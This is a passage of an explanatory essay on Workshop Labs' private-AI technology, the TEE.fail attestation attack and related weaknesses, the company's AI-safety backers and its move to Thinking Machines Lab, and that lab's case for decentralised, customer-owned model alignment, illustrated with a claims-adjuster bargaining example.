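Physical attacks are even more damaging, because they can defeat attestation on machines that appear fully up to date. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The processor encrypts this traffic, but it always encrypts the same data in the same way, which let the researchers recover a key that Intel's attestation relies on. With the key, they could make a computer with no protection pass as a genuine TEE. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer's device would have approved the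 connection and sent its data to a machine where the operator could read it.

Intel and AMD don't count this as a failure of their products, since they expect whoever runs a data centre to guard it. Intel's October 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, confirmed that the company still doesn't promise to stop such attacks. Chuang and colleagues point out that many services use TEEs precisely so that customers needn't trust the operator. They add that, according to Intel, an update can't fix the encryption on existing processors. They recommend that customers accept only chips from an approved list, or check that a machine is in a secure data centre.

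Another gap was that, as Verma and Drean note, confidential mode doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs on the generation that includes the H200s Workshop Labs used for Trellis. Trellis sent customers' data across those links at every expert layer, though as lists of numbers rather than readable text.

All of these attacks require control of the host machine, and the worst also require someone to be physically beside it with equipment. A Workshop Labs employee with a laptop could not have carried them out without help from Tinfoil or the data centre. This made misuse much harder than the single button push Drago warned about, but still possible. A determined buyer of the company with its own data centre would have been in a much better position to try.

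### Who holds the key

Silo's encryption protects whoever holds the key, who may not be the worker. Tinfoil's example of a customer is a bank that wants to use an AI company's voice system without letting that company see its data. A bank could use the same technology to train a model on its employees' emails, keep the key, and continue using the model after those employees had left. The TEE would then keep everyone but the bank from seeing the model, including the employees whose knowledge it contains.

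Even when a worker holds the key, employers and clients receive the finished work and can train another model on it. A rival model can also learn the job from colleagues who sell what they know.

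## Funding and the move to Thinking Machines

Workshop Labs' two known backers specialise in AI safety start-ups. In mid-2025 the company joined the first batch at Seldon Lab, an accelerator. Finn Metz, who came from venture capital and private equity, and Esben Kran, a co-founder of the safety research group Apart Research, set up Seldon to produce companies that make an AI catastrophe less likely. They described their plan for a later batch on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. Seldon would invest in each company at the start, advise its founders on which problem to tackle and how to sell, and then help them raise more money.

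The other backer was Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests only in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are secure and behave as they should. DNV, a Norwegian company best known for certifying ships, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund and listed Workshop Labs among the fund's first three investments. The other two were Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Alien Labs, which verifies the identities of people and AI agents.

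The size of Workshop Labs' funding round and the names of any other investors are not public. DNV's $2.5 million went to Juniper's fund as a whole. The $10 million reported for Seldon's first batch covers four companies, with no public breakdown.

The two backers are also connected through Kran, whose MATS profile lists him as a founder of Seldon and a platform partner at Juniper. Platform partners usually help a fund's companies rather than choose them, but Juniper's investment is still weaker evidence of outside confidence than an unconnected fund's would have been.

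DNV described Workshop Labs as building private, secure AI environments for "organizations and individuals handling sensitive data". This leaves out the aim of keeping people employed, which is understandable from an investor in assurance, and lists organisations before individuals. Banks and hospitals were always likely to be easier customers for a privacy product than individual workers, because they already have legal duties to protect data and budgets for it.

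Workshop Labs was a public benefit corporation, so its directors generally had to weigh its stated purpose against profit, but this didn't stop the shareholders from selling the company.

### The April 2026 deal

On 13 April 2026, Soumith Chintala, the chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, announced on X that Workshop Labs was joining his company. Blockchain.News' *Thinking Machines acquires Workshop Labs* (2026) calls this an acquisition, while Drago and Laine write only that Workshop Labs "joined". Neither company disclosed the terms. Both founders moved, but it is unclear whether Thinking Machines also took over Trellis, Silo or the personal models of people in Garden's closed beta. That matters because Silo was supposed to protect customers even if the company changed hands.

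The stated reason was a shared aim. According to Blockchain.News, Chintala wrote of AI that amplifies people rather than replacing them, and in its announcement Workshop Labs emphasised systems that keep human experts involved. Drago and Laine describe their start-up as an attempt to help people pass their skills to private AIs "that they control". They say the mission to build AI "compatible with human freedoms and institutions" continues at Thinking Machines. This goal is much broader, and a lab could pursue it without giving workers private models.

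Workshop Labs probably had a practical reason to join too. It had access to Tinker, Thinking Machines' post-training service, before the deal, and in March 2026 it was advertising Trellis as cheaper per token than Tinker. A small company would have struggled to keep that price advantage over a competitor with far more money and chips. By joining, the team could work on customising large models without paying for the machines.

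### The lab they joined

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Inshorts' *2 founding members of Mira Murati's AI startup join Meta*. A month before the Workshop Labs deal, the company agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. A machine like the one on which Workshop Labs tested Trellis draws about 10 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power roughly 100,000 of them. According to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026), the agreement was a sign that Murati meant to compete with the largest labs as well as build tools for other companies' models. Nvidia also made what Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Thinking Machines, called a "significant investment" in the company.

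The lab was losing senior people at the same time. The Next Web (2026) reported that by 21 April Meta had hired five of the lab's founding members, after Murati turned down a reported $1 billion offer for the whole company. One of them, Andrew Tulloch, reportedly received a package worth $1.5 billion over six years. Drago and Laine had argued that talented people have power because talent is still hard to buy, and Meta's hiring illustrates this well. The departures may also have made Thinking Machines keener to bring in a ready-made team.

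Tinker was the obvious link between the two companies. Thinking Machines had released it in October 2025, according to Veeravalli's *Thinking Machines Lab*. A customer supplies the data and writes a fairly short training program, which Thinking Machines runs on its own chips, so the customer doesn't have to rent a cluster or write anything like Trellis.

In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). It is about as large as Kimi K2 Thinking, the model Workshop Labs had built Trellis for. The lab trained Inkling from scratch, published the full weights and let customers fine-tune it on Tinker. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) notes that the lab built the model for firms to adapt and admitted it was not the best available. Inkling also eases Colin Raffel's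 worry about the supply of open-weight models, since it comes from an American company that earns money when people customise them.

The lab has kept growing since. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported negotiations to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-written news item from 6 November 2026, put the target at $5 billion and reported that earlier talks at a $50 billion valuation had collapsed. It also reported that the lab planned to publish the weights of a new 594-billion-parameter model, Inkling 2 Small, the following week. Even at four bits per parameter, the model would take up about 300 GB, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory.

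### "The Future Worth Building Is Human"

Three months after the deal, Thinking Machines Lab explained its purpose in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026). The essay is signed only "Thinking Machines", and there is no evidence that Drago or Laine worked on it. But it draws on the same 1945 Hayek article they took Workshop Labs' founding idea from.

Thinking Machines combines Hayek's ideas with those of Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher who wrote about tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The company gives the examples of a chef working on a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display. Both rely on know-how that outsiders can't easily see, and keep revising it as they find out what works. Thinking Machines argues that a centralised AI, however intelligent, would fail to gather such knowledge, as Hayek's central planners did.

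It makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where AI can advance rapidly without people. In both, the goal is precise and fixed, and the rules are public. Most paid work lacks at least one of these features.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's objection also applies here, because AI can turn much of this know-how into data that headquarters can hold. Thinking Machines partly answers this by arguing that the knowledge keeps changing, so a copy goes out of date. That is stronger than an argument that assumes the knowledge can't be copied. But how much it protects people depends on how fast their knowledge becomes outdated, and the essay's main evidence comes from one company, Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated production lines to develop their skills. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, said that people need knowledge and skill of their own before they can teach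 a machine.

The Toyota case supports the claim that a firm can benefit from keeping its experts. It provides less evidence about the experts' bargaining power, since Toyota owned the improved production line.

Thinking Machines Lab also criticises how the industry measures progress. METR's charts show the length of software tasks an AI can complete alone, but not what people and AI achieve together. Noqta's *Thinking Machines Manifesto* (2026), a summary by a firm that sells AI services, argues that a lab selling autonomous AI gains when customers hand over whole workflows, while a lab selling customisation gains when its customers stay different from one another. This advantage of Tinker's business model gives Thinking Machines a financial reason to keep its promise to firms.

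### Decentralised alignment

The essay also discusses whose values an AI should have. Alignment usually means making an AI act as its developers or users intend. According to Noqta, Thinking Machines worries that each lab uses its last flagship model to write training data for the next one and judge its answers. The new model picks up the old one's habits, and every user gets the same character. A single rulebook for all users would suppress differences between them, much as a planned economy suppresses the information in prices. Thinking Machines adds that central control over an AI's values would become "a locus of power to be captured".

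Its alternative is for organisations and individuals to train their own values into a model's weights. A prompt changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves deeper tendencies in place. If prompts could change a central model deeply, anyone could attack it by writing one. Fine-tuning limits such changes to whoever controls the training. The customer would keep a LoRA adapter. Thinking Machines hopes that safety would then come from many AIs, each trained differently, competing with and learning from one another.

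This fits the founders' earlier views. Laine had argued in "The Technology of Liberalism" that developers should build AI to increase people's freedom as well as their welfare. Drago and Laine also feared that a few people would control AI, which would be harder if many people owned their own models.

Diversity protects against some dangers better than others. If one hospital's model gives poor advice, other hospitals can notice and avoid the mistake, but a thousand safe models may not prevent the damage if one person trains a model to help make a pathogen. Noqta reports that Thinking Machines acknowledges the problem, citing John von Neumann's 1955 remark that nobody can quite separate a technology's useful and harmful sides. Workshop Labs had the same concern about releasing Trellis.

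Thinking Machines' size is also awkward, because the lab complains that most AI comes from a handful of places and, with a gigawatt of chips and a valuation of about $40 billion, is becoming one of them. It can reasonably reply that customising a weak model helps nobody and that strong models are expensive to train. Publishing the weights also limits its power over customers, because it can't take back a model they have already downloaded. But an adapter is tied to its base model, so customers who want to keep up with better models would need Thinking Machines, or someone equally rich, to keep publishing them.

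### Who owns the adjuster's model

In the essay, Thinking Machines Lab contrasts AI that helps an organisation develop its knowledge with AI that copies the knowledge and sells everyone the same product. That contrast concerns a conflict between firms and AI vendors, whereas Drago and Laine started from a conflict between firms and their workers. A tool that settles the conflict with vendors in a firm's favour can worsen the firm's conflict with its workers.

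Suppose a claims adjuster assesses storm damage for an insurer. Over fifteen years she has learned which roofers pad their estimates, which damage people tend to miss, and when it is cheaper to settle than to argue. A general model could do work worth $120,000 a year to the insurer. A model trained on her expertise could do work worth $180,000 without her, or $200,000 with her. She could earn $50,000 in another job. These numbers are invented and exclude the cost of running the models.

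The most the insurer would pay her is the difference between what it gets with her and what it gets if she leaves:

| | She owns the model | The insurer owns the model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work if she stays | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Value of the work if she leaves | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Most the insurer would pay her | $80,000 | $20,000 |

If she owns the model, she takes it with her when she leaves. Her pay would be between $50,000 and $80,000, and nearer the top if another insurer wanted her. If the insurer owns the model, her presence adds only $20,000, which is less than she could earn elsewhere. The insurer would let her go and keep using what she knows, so it would hold all the bargaining power from her expertise.

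Owning the model wouldn't necessarily save her job. Suppose she owns it and earns $65,000, which leaves the insurer with $135,000. If the insurer bought the model and ran it without her, it would have $180,000 a year before paying for the purchase, so it could offer her up to $45,000 a year. She would be better off accepting anything above $15,000 and taking the other job. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining is easy, ownership of property mostly determines who gets paid rather than how the work is done. She would stay only if she added more to the model than she could earn elsewhere.

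So individual ownership would give her an income from her expertise, though she might not keep her job. That is closer to the later stage of Drago and Laine's plan, in which people live partly on what their agents earn, than to Garden's slogan about becoming irreplaceable.

Thinking Machines' point that knowledge changes helps her somewhat. If the yearly value of the insurer's copy fell by $20,000 each year as builders and prices changed, after two years an up-to-date adjuster would add $60,000, enough to justify hiring one. But an insurer with fifty adjusters might need only a few of them to keep a shared model current.

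Tinker could be used to build either version, and the customer who runs the training would normally keep the adapter. When a model is trained on an employee's expertise, that customer is likely to be the employer, which holds the claim files and can write ownership of the model into the employment contract. The files also contain policyholders' personal details, so the employee couldn't simply copy them to train a model at home.

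A self-employed adjuster would have a better chance. In the United States, some independent adjusters work for several insurers, and public adjusters represent policyholders. They keep more of their own records and can take their expertise to another client, subject to the same privacy rules. They are the kind of customer Workshop Labs had in mind, and with Tinker they could train a model without building anything themselves. They would still need protection from whoever ran the service. In its essay, Thinking Machines Lab lists four technical directions (strong models, customisation tools, better interfaces and published research), but they don't include hiding customers' data from the operator, which was the purpose of Silo.
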